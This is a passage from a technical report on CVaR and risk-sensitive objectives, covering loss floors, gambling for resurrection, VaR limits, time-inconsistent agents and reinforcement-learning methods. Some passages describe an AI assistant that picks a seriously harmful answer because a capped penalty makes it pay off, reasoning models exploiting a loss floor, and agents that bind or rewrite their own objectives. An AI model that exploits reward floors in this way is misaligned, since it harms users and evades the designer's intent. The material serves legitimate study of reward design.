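With plain expected shortfall, the agent is indifferent to the fair bet and refuses the unfavourable one. If losses beyond 2 don't count, the agent prefers either bet to the sure 0. It would accept any chance of winning above one in six, although at one in six the bet loses about 6.7 on average.

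With such a loss floor, the agent seeks risk near the floor but still avoids it near the threshold. If it needs no further gain to reach the threshold, for example, the fair bet has an expected shortfall of 1 even with the floor, so the agent refuses it. A designer can add a floor unintentionally, for instance by capping large penalties or ending an episode after the first serious failure. A static CVaR agent trained on such returns has the same floor in its objective, because CVaR can only average the losses that the return contains.

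In economics, the classic floor on losses is limited liability, the rule that a company's shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Suppose a company owes 100 but has only 60 left. If it does nothing, its creditors get the 60 and the shareholders get nothing. If it stakes the 60 on a project that returns 200 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, the shareholders have a 10% chance of keeping 100, for an expected gain of 10. The creditors' expected payment falls from 60 to 10. The shareholders therefore prefer the project even though it loses 40 in expected value. Jensen and Meckling (1976), whose theory of the firm is the usual starting point on such conflicts, say their theory explains why lenders often restrict what a borrowing company may do, and why companies themselves propose such restrictions.

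Failing banks are in the same position, and deposit insurance removes one of the usual checks on them, because insured depositors have little reason to withdraw. The standard example is the US savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Many savings and loans, which were mortgage lenders, had already lost more than their capital but stayed open, and some raised new insured deposits to fund speculative property investments. The owners kept the institution if the investments paid off, while the insurer bore most of the additional loss if they failed.

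Political leaders can face a floor too. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses a head of state who knows more than the public about whether a war is worth fighting. Citizens cannot judge the decision itself, so they have to judge the leader by how the war turns out. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, stopping it means losing office, so the leader continues a war that well-informed citizens would end. The floor comes from a penalty meant to prevent excessive risk-taking. Removal from office is the same penalty however much damage the war does, so it no longer deters a leader who expects to be removed anyway.

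*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that risk-seeking doesn't require hidden information. In its model, each leader cares only about staying in power, and the number of supporters depends on the outcome of the war. Everyone knows the expected outcome. A leader can replace it with any gamble that has the same mean, for instance by adopting a new weapon or stripping one front of troops to attack on another.

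Suppose a leader at war needs an outcome of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 to stay in office, but can expect only 0.3. Accepting 0.3 means certain removal. A gamble that gives 0.5 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise has the same mean and keeps the leader in office 60% of the time. The leader would take the gamble even if the probability were 40%, although the mean would then be only 0.2. Goemans and Fey point out that such a leader is risk-neutral about holding office. The leader seeks risk in the war's outcome only because of how that outcome determines who stays in power.

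Their historical case is Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. German leaders were pessimistic about winning, and they feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy and the social order that kept them in power. They knew the submarine campaign would probably bring the United States into the war. British leaders also knew of the threat but chose not to offer terms that might have averted it. The account fits the model well, but it is only one case, and Goemans and Fey present it as a demonstration that the mechanism operated there, not as a statistical test.

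### Episodes that end at ruin

A floor can also arise when an episode stops as soon as the agent runs out of resources. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards, and who collects nothing more once the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises its expected total reward, without CVaR or any other risk measure. Because the budget cannot go below zero, any loss larger than the current budget b counts as a loss of b.

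The agent escapes part of every loss that exceeds its budget, which favours risky actions. But if it is ruined, it also loses all the rewards it could have earned afterwards, which favours survival. Which effect is stronger depends on how many steps remain.

One of the paper's examples shows both effects. The agent has a budget of 1 and chooses in each round between a sure 1 and a fair flip for +10 or −10. The sure 1 has the higher mean when the full loss of 10 is counted. In the last round, however, taking it leaves the agent with 2, while flipping leaves it with 11 or 0, an average of 5.5. With three rounds left, flipping first gives an average final budget of 6.875, compared with 6.5 for taking the sure 1 first. With ten rounds left, the agent does better by taking the sure 1, because ruin would make it miss too many later rewards.

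Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An agent with a small budget close to the end takes the action with the best upside, whatever its downside. If a long horizon makes future rewards valuable enough, an agent with a small budget chooses the action most likely to keep it going. An agent with a large enough budget maximises the mean.

They define risk-seeking as choosing by the expected value of the good outcomes alone, and they say this differs from the usual definition. An agent could meet their definition without liking spread in outcomes for its own sake. In the last round of the coin game, though, the agent also passes the stricter test. If it were offered a sure 0 instead of the sure 1, it would end with 1, and the fair flip for 10 would still give it 5.5 on average.

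In another of their examples, an AI assistant's user leaves when accumulated satisfaction drops to zero. The assistant can give a moderate answer, which pleases the user (+10) with probability 90% and disappoints (−20) with probability 10%. Or it can give an extreme answer, which pleases with probability 95% and does serious harm (−100) with probability 5%. The moderate answer has a mean of 7 and the extreme answer 4.5. But if one exchange remains and satisfaction stands at 10, the assistant can lose at most 10 from either failure. The extreme answer is then worth 9 and the moderate one 8, so the assistant picks the extreme one.

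Raising the penalty for serious harm from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing, because the assistant already ignores any part of the penalty beyond the first 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that a designer who can only adjust the rewards for outcomes must reward the outcomes of safer actions. This is sure to work only if some safer action shares no outcomes with the harmful one. They also suggest making the agent plan over a longer horizon. Static CVaR has the same limitation, because changing the level α cannot restore losses cut off by the end of the episode.

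The paper includes a small test of language models that are now old. In the coin game with a budget of $1 and three rounds, the reasoning models OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flip when told to think for as long as they needed, and the sure dollar when told to think as little as possible. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering, also chose the sure dollar. With ten rounds, all five models chose the safe option.

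Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe these results as qualitative. The instructions were also ambiguous about whether a bankrupt player still owes the unpaid part of the $10. If the debt counts, the sure dollar is the right choice at any horizon. The test is therefore some evidence that a model will exploit a loss floor when it can work out the consequences and is told to maximise its expected returns, but little evidence of a preference for risk itself.

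### Targets and value at risk

An agent that maximises its chance of reaching a target has an even stronger reason to take bad bets, because missing the target narrowly is as bad for it as losing everything. In the 1960s, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed that when every bet pays even money and the chance of winning is below half, the best strategy for such an agent is bold play. The agent stakes everything it has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

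Suppose a gambler has 5, wants 10, and wins each bet with probability 40%. Staking all 5 at once succeeds 40% of the time. Betting 1 at a time succeeds less than 12% of the time, because the casino's advantage accumulates over repeated bets. A static CVaR agent with the same capital and a threshold of 10 would not play at all.

Maximising VaR has a similar effect, because VaR ignores how bad the results are within the worst α share. Bäuerle and Ott compare a sure −0.5 with an even chance of 0 or −2. At α = 0.6, the gamble's VaR is 0, because the probability of −2 is only 0.5. An agent that maximises VaR therefore takes the gamble, even though its mean is −1. The gamble's CVaR is about −1.7, so an agent that maximises CVaR takes the sure −0.5.

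Banks and funds more often use VaR as a limit than as an objective. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, study an investor under such a limit. The investor has ordinary risk-averse preferences and can trade continuously, but must keep the probability of ending with wealth below a set floor to at most α. In their main numerical example, the floor is 90% of initial wealth and α is 1%.

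Under the best plan, the investor invests much as someone without the limit would if the market does well, and ends with exactly the required 90% if it does moderately badly. In the worst 1% of market outcomes, the investor has no protection. Protection costs the most in those outcomes, and the limit allows the investor to fail with probability 1%, so leaving them uninsured is the cheapest way to comply.

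To pay for protection in moderately bad markets, the investor gives up some wealth in all the others, including the very worst. The limit therefore makes large losses less frequent but increases the size of the largest ones. Basak and Shapiro prove that, with a standard utility function and steady market conditions, expected losses in the worst outcomes are at least as large as they would be without the limit.

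The investor's trading before the end date also looks like an attempt at recovery. As the market falls, the investor first sells shares to keep wealth from falling below the floor. If the market falls further and the floor becomes hard to reach, the investor buys back enough shares to hold more than an unconstrained investor would. A rise could still lift wealth back to the floor, while a further fall would only add to losses that the limit doesn't restrict. Once there is almost no chance of reaching the floor, the investor returns to the ordinary holding.

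Basak and Shapiro then replace the limit on the probability of a loss with a limit on its expected size, measured at market prices. Under this rule, the investor never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks than an unconstrained investor would, and losses in the worst markets are smaller than with no rule. The investor, the market and the floor are the same under both limits, so the difference in results comes from how each limit treats losses below the floor. The expected loss limited here is closely related to the expected shortfall that a static CVaR agent minimises.

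The severity of the problem with VaR depends on the market model. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) add sudden price jumps and find that the investor moves towards insuring against all losses, which reduces the problem. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg study a whole market containing such investors and find that VaR limits tend to reduce volatility, as regulators intend, but sometimes make extreme losses more likely. Basak and Shapiro suggest that VaR use could help explain the large losses of some banks and hedge funds in August 1998, but they do not test this.

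### How investment strategies respond to losses

Research on long-term investing helps test the theory because it compares objectives that are all meant to be cautious. One of the oldest is mean-variance, which trades a higher average return against a smaller variance. Forsyth and Vetzal (2022), in *Multi-period Mean Expected-Shortfall Strategies*, calculate how an investor who commits to the best mean-variance plan would split money between US shares and short-term government debt over five years. They base their market model on data from 1926 to 2019.

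With an initial wealth of 1,000 and no limit on borrowing, the investor starts with shares worth about 1.6 times total wealth. If wealth falls by about 40%, this ratio rises to more than 4 because the investor borrows heavily to buy more of the shares that have just lost money. Without further restrictions, the ratio has no upper limit as wealth approaches zero.

An investor who does this is still risk-averse, although it looks like a desperate gamble. The mean-variance plan is equivalent to minimising the average squared distance from a wealth target, which is 1,736 in this example. If the investor is D below the target, a fair bet of size d raises the average squared distance from D² to D² + d². The increase is d² whatever the distance, so the investor always refuses the bet. The benefit of a higher mean, however, grows with distance. Shares have a higher expected return than government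 debt, so an investor further below the target is willing to bear more risk to get that return.

Forsyth and Vetzal propose a different objective, which adds mean final wealth to CVaR at α = 0.05. They describe the resulting strategy as "cut your losses and ride your gains". The investor cannot borrow and starts with about 85% in shares. That proportion stays high if the portfolio does well, but if it does badly, the investor quickly moves into government debt to protect the worst 5% of outcomes. Forsyth and Vetzal acknowledge that an investor who sells after an early fall may have little chance of recovering, and would do particularly badly in a crash followed by a quick rebound, such as the one at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

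At most wealth levels, a strategy based on CVaR responds to losses by taking less risk. But if an investor's wealth suddenly drops far below the threshold (about 786 in the five-year example), the strategy moves back into shares, in what Forsyth and Vetzal call "a last ditch attempt to recover". The drop has to be sudden because an investor whose wealth falls gradually will have sold most of the shares on the way down.

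The objective explains this pattern. Each extra unit of final wealth adds 1 to the score above the threshold and 21 below it, where the CVaR term contributes another 1/0.05, or 20. The investor is therefore cautious around the threshold, where the rate changes, and close to risk-neutral far from it on either side. By contrast, an investor who follows a VaR limit takes the most extra risk as the floor becomes hard to reach.

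The last-ditch purchase of shares is also a favourable bet, because in the market model shares return nearly 9% a year on average after inflation and short-term government debt returns about 0.5%. If government debt had the higher expected return, an investor with this objective would have no reason to buy shares after a crash, however large the loss.

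## Re-evaluating risk at every step, and what training methods produce

A re-evaluating agent applies CVaR at each step to the return still to come, always at the same α, so its past losses don't affect the calculation. At α = 0.2, a coin flip between −10 and +12 has a CVaR of −10, so the agent prefers a sure 0 whether it has just lost 20 or won 20. It refuses the flip at any α below about 0.92. A precommitted agent accepts the same flip at its last decision if it needs a return of more than 10.

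Past losses can still affect a re-evaluating agent indirectly, by changing what it can win or lose next. Suppose α = 0.7 and ruin ends the episode, so an agent with only 2 left can lose no more than 2. Because of this limit, it accepts the flip, which it would refuse with 10 left. It would accept even if the win were only 8, which would make the flip a losing bet if the full loss counted.

Ignoring the past makes the agent inconsistent. In the two-stage tree, it plans to gamble after the setback but then takes the sure 0. Its later choice is more cautious than its plan, unlike in familiar examples such as dieting and saving, where a prudent planner later gives in.

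Re-evaluating made the agent more cautious than its original plan after a setback in the first example, but it can also make an agent take more risk than it planned after good luck. Suppose α = 0.5 and an episode ends at 0 with probability 20%. Otherwise the agent chooses between a sure 1.5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 60% and otherwise 0. From the start, the sure 1.5 is the better plan, with a CVaR of 0.9. If the agent plans to gamble, 52% of runs end at 0, so CVaR is 0. But once the agent has survived the first step, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes averages 2, more than the sure 1.5, so a re-evaluating agent gambles.

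### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Economists and philosophers have studied this problem mostly for people whose tastes change. Robert Strotz set out the main responses in the 1950s, Peter Hammond developed the analysis in the 1970s, and Edward McClennen defended keeping to one's plan in a 1990 book. A naive agent picks the plan that looks best now, assumes it will carry the plan out, and switches plans if it changes its mind. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes the best first step given those choices. A resolute agent keeps to its plan even when a fresh evaluation would favour another.

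To see the difference, add one option to the two-stage tree. Before anything else happens, the agent can take a sure 0.5 and stop.

| Agent | First choice | After a setback | CVaR from the start | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | enters the tree | takes the sure 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Sophisticated | takes the sure 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resolute | enters the tree | gambles | 0.7 | 1.87 |

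The naive agent enters because it expects a CVaR of 0.7, but it gets 0. The sophisticated agent knows that it would become too cautious to follow its plan, so it gives up a 90% chance of 2 to avoid that situation.

A capable agent has little reason to stay naive, since it only needs to predict its own behaviour accurately to improve. Naivety can also cost it money. Suppose the agent is due to receive 2 with probability 90% and 0 after a setback. For a fee of 0.1, a trader offers to replace the 0 with the gamble from the tree. The agent accepts because its CVaR rises from 0 to 0.6. If the setback occurs, the trader offers to take the gamble back for a fee of 1. The agent accepts again because the gamble's CVaR is now −2. It has paid 1.1 to return to its original position. A sophisticated agent would turn down the first trade, and a resolute agent would turn down the second.

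It is harder to say whether the agent should go further and become resolute. By the standard it holds at the start, resoluteness can't do worse, because the best plan overall is at least as good as the best plan its later selves would accept. But the plan was attractive partly because of how the worst tenth of all runs looked, and after the setback most of those runs can no longer happen. If the agent re-evaluates then, the gamble scores −2 and the alternative 0. McClennen argues that agents who can keep to their plans do better than those who can't. Before the uncertainty resolves, that is a good reason to want to be such an agent. After the setback, I don't think it gives an agent that cares only about CVaR from that point on a reason to gamble.

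Such an agent does have a reason to bind its later self while it can. If the sure 0.5 isn't available, it should be willing to give up as much as 0.7 at the start for a device that forces it to gamble after a setback. The device must be hard to escape, because after the setback the agent would give up as much as 2 to get out of it.

An agent could bind itself by signing a contract, handing the later decision to another program, or replacing its objective with a fixed threshold. In the last case it becomes a precommitted agent, which is risk-neutral once it falls far enough behind. A designer who chose re-evaluation to keep past losses from affecting behaviour would then lose that protection. This argument is based on incentives rather than observations of trained systems, and it applies only if the agent plans ahead and can bind itself.

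### Thirty years of pension saving

Forsyth (2020), in *Multiperiod Mean Conditional Value at Risk Asset Allocation*, measured the benefit of resoluteness in a realistic problem. Starting with nothing, a 35-year-old saves $20,000 a year for 30 years and once a year divides the savings between a US share index and short-term government debt. Borrowing and short selling are not allowed. Forsyth fitted the market model to data from 1926 to 2017 and adjusted all amounts for inflation. The objective is CVaR of final wealth at α = 0.05 plus a weight times mean final wealth.

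The precommitted investor solves this problem once and follows the solution. The investor whom Forsyth calls time-consistent is sophisticated in Strotz's sense: each year's choice is the best one given what the same investor will choose in later years. Forsyth set the weight on the mean separately for each so that both had roughly the same median wealth as a simple strategy that always holds 40% in shares. Over 2.56 million simulated careers, the results in thousands of dollars were:

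| Strategy | Average of worst 5% | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 683 | 1,067 | 2,433 |
| Always 40% in shares | 598 | 1,084 | 1,162 |
| Sophisticated | 530 | 1,079 | 1,341 |

The investor pays in 600 over the 30 years. The sophisticated strategy loses part of that in its worst 5% of outcomes, while even the constant mix roughly preserves it in its own worst 5%. The precommitted strategy has a better tail and a higher mean than the sophisticated one, so it scores higher at the start whatever weight the investor puts on the mean. The different weights Forsyth used to match the medians therefore can't explain the precommitted strategy's advantage.

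The sophisticated strategy is harder to compute, so its numbers are less precise. Forsyth estimates that an exact solution would have a worst-5% average of about 540 and a median of about 990, which would still leave a gap.

The sophisticated investor does badly because it barely responds to changes in its wealth. Forsyth proves that for someone who invests a lump sum and adds nothing later, the best fraction to hold in shares depends only on the date. If wealth doubles, every possible final outcome and the recalculated CVaR threshold double too, so the best fraction is the same after losing half the money as after doubling it. With annual contributions, wealth still matters a little, mainly while it is small compared with the contributions to come.

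Forsyth argues that this isn't how people think about a shortfall. Someone with a billion dollars might worry about ending with less than 50 million, or 5% of current wealth, while someone with one million might worry about ending with less than 500,000, or 50%. The precommitted investor's threshold, about $807,000 in this problem, is fixed when the plan begins, so the strategy responds to whether savings are on track. Like Bäuerle and Ott, Forsyth answers the charge of inconsistency by building the fixed threshold into the objective, which leaves the investor no incentive to depart from the plan.

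I find this a persuasive case for fixing the threshold, but I have two reservations. Forsyth assumes an investor who cares only about the distribution of final wealth as seen from the start, and a person reconsidering in year 20 might reject that standard. Also, as in Forsyth and Vetzal's study, taking extra risk after losses is usually a favourable bet under the market model.

### Fixing an amount instead of a share

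Dang and Chen (2025), in *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization*, argue that the risk measure is as much to blame for the poor results as planning around one's later choices. They compare CVaR with its inverse, the buffered probability of exceedance. CVaR is the average of a fixed share of the worst outcomes. To find the buffered probability, one fixes the average instead, which they call the disaster level, and calculates what share of the worst outcomes has that average. For the returns in this report's first example, the worst 20% average −5, so the buffered probability for a disaster level of −5 is 20%.

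Dang and Chen prove that, with suitable weights on the mean, CVaR and the buffered probability lead a precommitted investor to the same strategies. A sophisticated investor's strategies differ between the two measures, because the buffered probability uses a disaster level in dollars that doesn't grow or shrink with current wealth. The investor can recompute the threshold each year, but the outcomes below it must still average the disaster level. In tests based on 88 years of US data, Dang and Chen compared the two sophisticated strategies at the same mean final wealth. The one using the buffered probability had a higher CVaR and better results at the 5th and 95th percentiles, but its median was noticeably lower.

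A re-evaluating agent that uses this measure no longer ignores its losses. If it has lost so much that the average outcome is below the disaster level whatever it does, every strategy has a buffered probability of 100%. The agent then ranks strategies only by their mean, so it is risk-neutral again. A fixed amount in the objective, such as the disaster level, makes an agent's attitude to risk depend on past losses, and an agent can have one without being precommitted.

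### What the policy can see

Researchers who train agents with CVaR rarely say which of these agents they want. Which one they get depends on how the method chooses actions and on whether the policy's input includes the reward accumulated so far. Suppose α = 0.2 and an episode begins with a 20% chance of losing a fixed amount. The agent then chooses between a sure 0 and the flip between −10 and +12, and the state doesn't record whether the loss occurred. The table gives the best policy of each kind and its CVaR for two sizes of loss.

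| How the agent chooses | Initial loss of 15 | Initial loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| By CVaR of the whole return, seeing past reward | flips only after the loss (−14) | flips after the loss, indifferent otherwise (−29) |
| By CVaR of the whole return, seeing only the current state | never flips (−15) | always flips (−29) |
| By CVaR afresh at the decision | never flips (−15) | never flips (−30) |

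An agent in the middle row has to behave the same way whether or not it has lost. With an initial loss of 15, the flip would hurt runs without the loss more than it would help those with it. With a loss of 30, the runs with the loss make up the whole tail, so the agent flips every time, even when it has lost nothing. It has the precommitted agent's objective but can't adapt to its losses, and it doesn't re-evaluate risk at each step.

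### Learning from the worst episodes

The most direct training method is a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy in small steps to improve the objective. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the usual version for CVaR. The program runs a batch of episodes, finds the cutoff return for the worst α share of them, and uses only the episodes below that cutoff. It makes the actions taken in those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's return fell below the cutoff.

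This targets static CVaR directly, but in practice most such methods train policies that depend only on the current state. Muni and colleagues point out that the current state is not, in general, enough for an optimal static CVaR policy. Luo and Delage defend the restriction for its simplicity and cite a series of papers in which such policies performed well. The restriction may also matter less when the state includes a bank balance, a fuel gauge or a score, because these can show how much has been lost and the policy may learn to respond.

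At α = 0.05, the method also learns from only 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000. The discarded episodes include the best ones, so when the policy occasionally finds a good strategy, the program learns nothing from it. Luo and Delage, following Greenberg and colleagues, call this "blindness to success". The program can also fail to learn from bad episodes. If 10% of early episodes end in the same crash with the same return, and no episode does worse, every return in the worst 5% equals the cutoff. The adjustment is then zero, so the program learns nothing about how to avoid the crash.

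Researchers have tried several remedies. One is to generate dangerous situations more often during training, which requires some control over the environment. Another is to mix the policy with a risk-neutral one, which works best if the two would agree in most states. A third, return capping, lowers any episode return above the threshold to the threshold, then trains the agent to maximise the mean, so all episodes contribute. A precommitted agent maximises the same capped mean once it has fixed its threshold.

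Luo and Delage's remedy adds a second term to the objective, the average of VaR over all levels below α. For smooth distributions this average equals CVaR, so the goal stays the same. Unlike CVaR, VaR has a step-by-step formula that can use every episode. In their experiments, the combined method learned considerably faster than the plain policy gradient. The trained policy still depends only on the current state.

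### Choosing by CVaR at every state

Distributional reinforcement learning seems to offer an easier route. The program learns the whole distribution of returns that follow each action, not just the mean. An ordinary agent then takes the action with the highest mean return, and it seems natural to make it cautious by choosing the action with the highest CVaR instead. Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, write that many algorithms, including those that learn only from recorded data, do this because it is so simple.

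*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) showed that this rule does not always lead to the best policy for either static or nested CVaR. The proof uses small counterexamples, which are easy to follow with α = 0.2 and illustrative numbers.

In the first, the agent chooses between a sure 0.05 and a process that pays 1 unless two mishaps happen in a row, each with probability 30%. Under nested CVaR, each step is valued at its worse result, so the process is worth 0 and the sure 0.05 is optimal. The distributional method instead computes CVaR from the 9% chance that the whole process fails, which gives 0.55, so it chooses the process and misses the nested optimum.

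In the second example, an episode pays 1 with probability 70%. Otherwise the agent chooses between a sure 0.05 and another 70% chance of 1. If it gambles, only 9% of runs end with nothing, and the CVaR from the start, averaged over the worst fifth of runs, is 0.55. But when the agent has to choose, the worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes are all zeros, so the method takes the 0.05. This lowers the CVaR from the start to 0.05.

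The failures above follow from the kind of agent this rule produces. The program learns the returns that follow from the actions it will actually take later, and picks the action with the best CVaR given those returns. If training settles, the result is a sophisticated re-evaluating agent. It ignores accumulated losses, as a designer may want, but it doesn't maximise the CVaR of the whole episode. It could also learn by trial and error to commit itself in advance. If some early action prevented it from becoming too cautious later, the returns after that action would have a better tail and the rule would favour it.

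*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which re-evaluating CVaR at every step leads an agent to choose a much worse plan. The agent decides twice between paying 5 for certain and taking a gamble that pays 100 with probability 90% and −10 with probability 10%. At α = 0.1, the gamble's CVaR is −10, so the agent pays 5 at the second decision. Given that later choice, the CVaR at the first decision is −10 for paying and −15 for gambling, so the agent pays there too and always ends with −10. Gambling twice has a mean of 178 and a CVaR of 79, because its worst tenth consists of a 1% chance of −20 and a 9% chance of 90. (The paper prints 7.9 because it leaves out the division by 0.1.) Zhou and colleagues also prove that repeated updates under this rule are not guaranteed in general to converge to the right values. They propose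 using a policy that depends on the whole history.

Lim and Malik's remedy uses less memory. It turns a re-evaluating agent into a precommitted one with a single extra number. The agent makes its first choice by CVaR and stores the VaR of that choice as its threshold. It then tracks the return still needed to reach the threshold and picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below that needed return. Training uses a matching rule.

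The guarantee is limited, however, because the program still stores only one distribution of returns for each state and action, while the right distribution generally depends on how much the agent still needs. Lim and Malik prove that their agent acts optimally if only one policy is optimal, that policy depends only on the current state, and the program has learned the policy's returns correctly. They leave open whether training always leads to optimal behavior, although it did in simple tests, including some where the optimal policy depended on past rewards.

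### Putting the needed return into the state

The fully general solution is to include the needed return in the state throughout training. Moghimi and Ku do this for a broader family of risk measures that includes combinations of CVaR and the mean. Their program tracks accumulated reward and the current discount. It alternates between improving the policy for a fixed utility function and updating that function.

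Bäuerle and Ott's original construction is awkward for learning because the agent gets no reward until the end of the episode, when it receives its shortfall as a penalty. In a long episode, it is hard to tell which actions caused the shortfall. Muni and colleagues also prove that the only bounded value function that solves the original equations is zero everywhere, which makes it useless for choosing actions.

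They solve both problems by paying the agent at each step for reducing the amount it needs. If the needed return is b and the reward is r, the training reward is

max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0)

An agent that is 20 below the threshold receives a training reward of 3 if it gains 3 and −3 if it loses 3. An agent that is 20 above the threshold receives 0 in both cases. An agent exactly at the threshold receives 0 for a gain of 3 and −3 for a loss of 3. Far below the threshold, the training reward equals the ordinary reward, so the agent is risk-neutral there.

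Tracking the needed return also lets the program learn more from each step. The needed return changes by simple arithmetic, so after observing one step the program can calculate what that step would have meant for an agent that needed any other amount. Muni and colleagues update all these cases at once. They tested the method on a simulated robot that is penalized 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater, and that sometimes slips in the wrong direction. As α fell, the robot switched from a short route to a longer one with fewer crater entries, and at low α it had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral robot. The test environments were small enough for the program to store a separate value for every state. Muni and colleagues leave larger problems, which need neural networks, to later work.

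### Tracking the level

The remaining methods store the changing level α instead of the needed return. The level seems more convenient to track because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the needed return can take a wide range of values. Chow and colleagues proposed the standard procedure in 2015, and many later methods built on it. In 2023, Hau and colleagues found cases where the procedure returns the wrong policy.

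Godbout and Durand explain why. The rule for dividing a level among the next states is exact when the agent's actions are given, but problems arise when the actions depend on the level. Suppose α = 0.5. Half of all runs return 2, and the other half reach a choice between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 4. The worst half of runs averages 1 whichever option the agent picks.

At that choice, the procedure's policy takes the sure 1 if its level is below two thirds and gambles if the level is higher. The procedure evaluates this policy by the worst way to divide the tail between the two halves. This evaluation misses the worst case for the sure 1, which needs a level of 1 at the choice, because the policy gambles at that level. It also misses the worst case for the gamble, which needs a level of 0.5, because the policy takes the sure 1 there. The procedure instead uses a level of two thirds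 and reports a value of 1.33, which no policy achieves. If a sure 1.2 were available at the start, an agent following the procedure would turn it down and end up with a CVaR of 1.

Godbout and Durand prove that the reported value is never too low but can be too high. They trace the errors to cases like this one, where the levels needed for a correct evaluation conflict with the actions those levels trigger. The planner of Rigter and colleagues, which chose the policy with the highest mean among those with the best CVaR, is one of the methods built on this procedure, so its first stage can miss the best CVaR. The simulated results still show how its policies performed.

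A better algorithm would not entirely remove the problem. Godbout and Durand construct an environment where no single policy based on the state and current level is optimal for every starting α, because different starting levels require conflicting actions. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk aversion that matters. Tracking the needed return avoids this conflict, because α then affects only the threshold from which the agent starts.

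## Nested CVaR: consistent, and cautious in a different way

Re-evaluating and nested agents both ignore their past losses. A re-evaluating agent may abandon its own plans, but a nested agent keeps to its plans because every early choice already accounts for how cautious the agent will be later. The drawback is that the nested agent's caution depends on how many steps a danger takes to unfold, and is sometimes extreme.

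The agent values each state with this recursion:

value of a state = max over actions of CVaR(reward + γ × value of the next state)

The level α is the same at every step, and each CVaR covers only the randomness of that step. The agent starts at the last decision and works back. In the two-stage tree at α = 0.1, it values the second decision at 0, because the sure 0 beats a gamble whose worst tenth averages −2. At the start, it faces a 90% chance of 2 and a 10% chance of reaching that second decision, which it values at 0. The worst tenth is therefore worth 0, and so is the whole tree.

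### Why the calculation runs backwards

Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, shows that this backward calculation needs only two properties of CVaR. The first is that improving some of the next states without worsening any can't lower CVaR, so the agent can choose the best action in each later state separately, regardless of how it got there. The second is translation invariance, which lets the agent ignore rewards it has already collected.

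Static CVaR also has both properties, but the agent sets its threshold at the start, when branches that later become impossible still count. Shapiro points out that the sum of the CVaRs of each step's reward, all computed from the start, has the same problem, even though it looks almost nested. Each CVaR in the sum has its own threshold, and the agent fixes all of them before it learns anything.

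Nesting is also nearly the only way to get consistency. Andrzej Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that any time-consistent evaluation of a stream of rewards must have the nested form, provided that a known current reward is added unchanged to the score and a stream of zeros scores zero. A designer could still use a one-step measure other than CVaR, or CVaR with a different α at each step.

Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier (2019), in *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula*, reach a similar conclusion from almost no assumptions. They require only that two prospects with the same scores tomorrow, and the same rewards until then, also have the same score today. This means that today's score can depend on the future only through tomorrow's scores, which is what nesting amounts to. They show with four equally likely outcomes that static CVaR fails even this test. Converted to returns,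 with α = 0.5, the example is:

| | If state 1 occurs | If state 2 occurs | Static CVaR today | Nested CVaR today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prospect | −3 or −3 | −2 or −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Second prospect | −3 or −1 | −2 or −2 | −2.5 | −3 |

Tomorrow, both prospects will have a CVaR of −3 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. Static CVaR still ranks the second prospect higher today, because only one of its four outcomes is −3. The nested agent can't take this into account, because by the time it works back to today, it has replaced the outcomes in state 1 with their CVaR of −3.

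Agents can learn nested values from experience. In *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, Coache and Jaimungal (2022) train one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate the nested value of each state. They measure the risk of a single step by simulating many possible next steps from every state the program visits. They say this takes a lot of computation. However, the policy needs no record of past rewards.

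### Losses no longer loosen the agent's caution

Unlike a precommitted agent, the nested agent at α = 0.2 refuses the coin flip between −10 and +12 at its last decision, no matter how much it has already lost.

The nested agent also refuses the small fair coin toss from an earlier example, which helped the precommitted agent by bringing its total into line with its later options. The nested agent's later choices don't depend on its total, so the toss only adds risk.

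Nested CVaR's consistency also means that the agent has no reason to restrict its later choices or replace its objective, because it already agrees with the choices it will make. In the two-stage tree, a re-evaluating agent would pay for a device that forces it to gamble after a setback, whereas the nested agent would pay to avoid the device, because it would lower the value of the tree from 0 to −2.

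Losses still matter when they change what can happen next. At the last decision, the nested agent is identical to the re-evaluating agent, so a rule that ends the episode at ruin can encourage the same risk-taking in both. Losses can also reduce the size of the nested agent's bets. Shapiro considers a nested investor who splits wealth among several assets, when each period's returns are independent of the past. The best split for each period is the one that would be best if that period were the only one, regardless of the investor's wealth. After losing half its money, the investor keeps the same proportions and so holds half as much of each asset.

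The number of periods left doesn't affect this investor's choice either. If returns have the same distribution every year, an investor who would avoid shares for a single year also avoids them for 30 years, even if shares are very likely to come out ahead over that time.

### The worst share of a worst share

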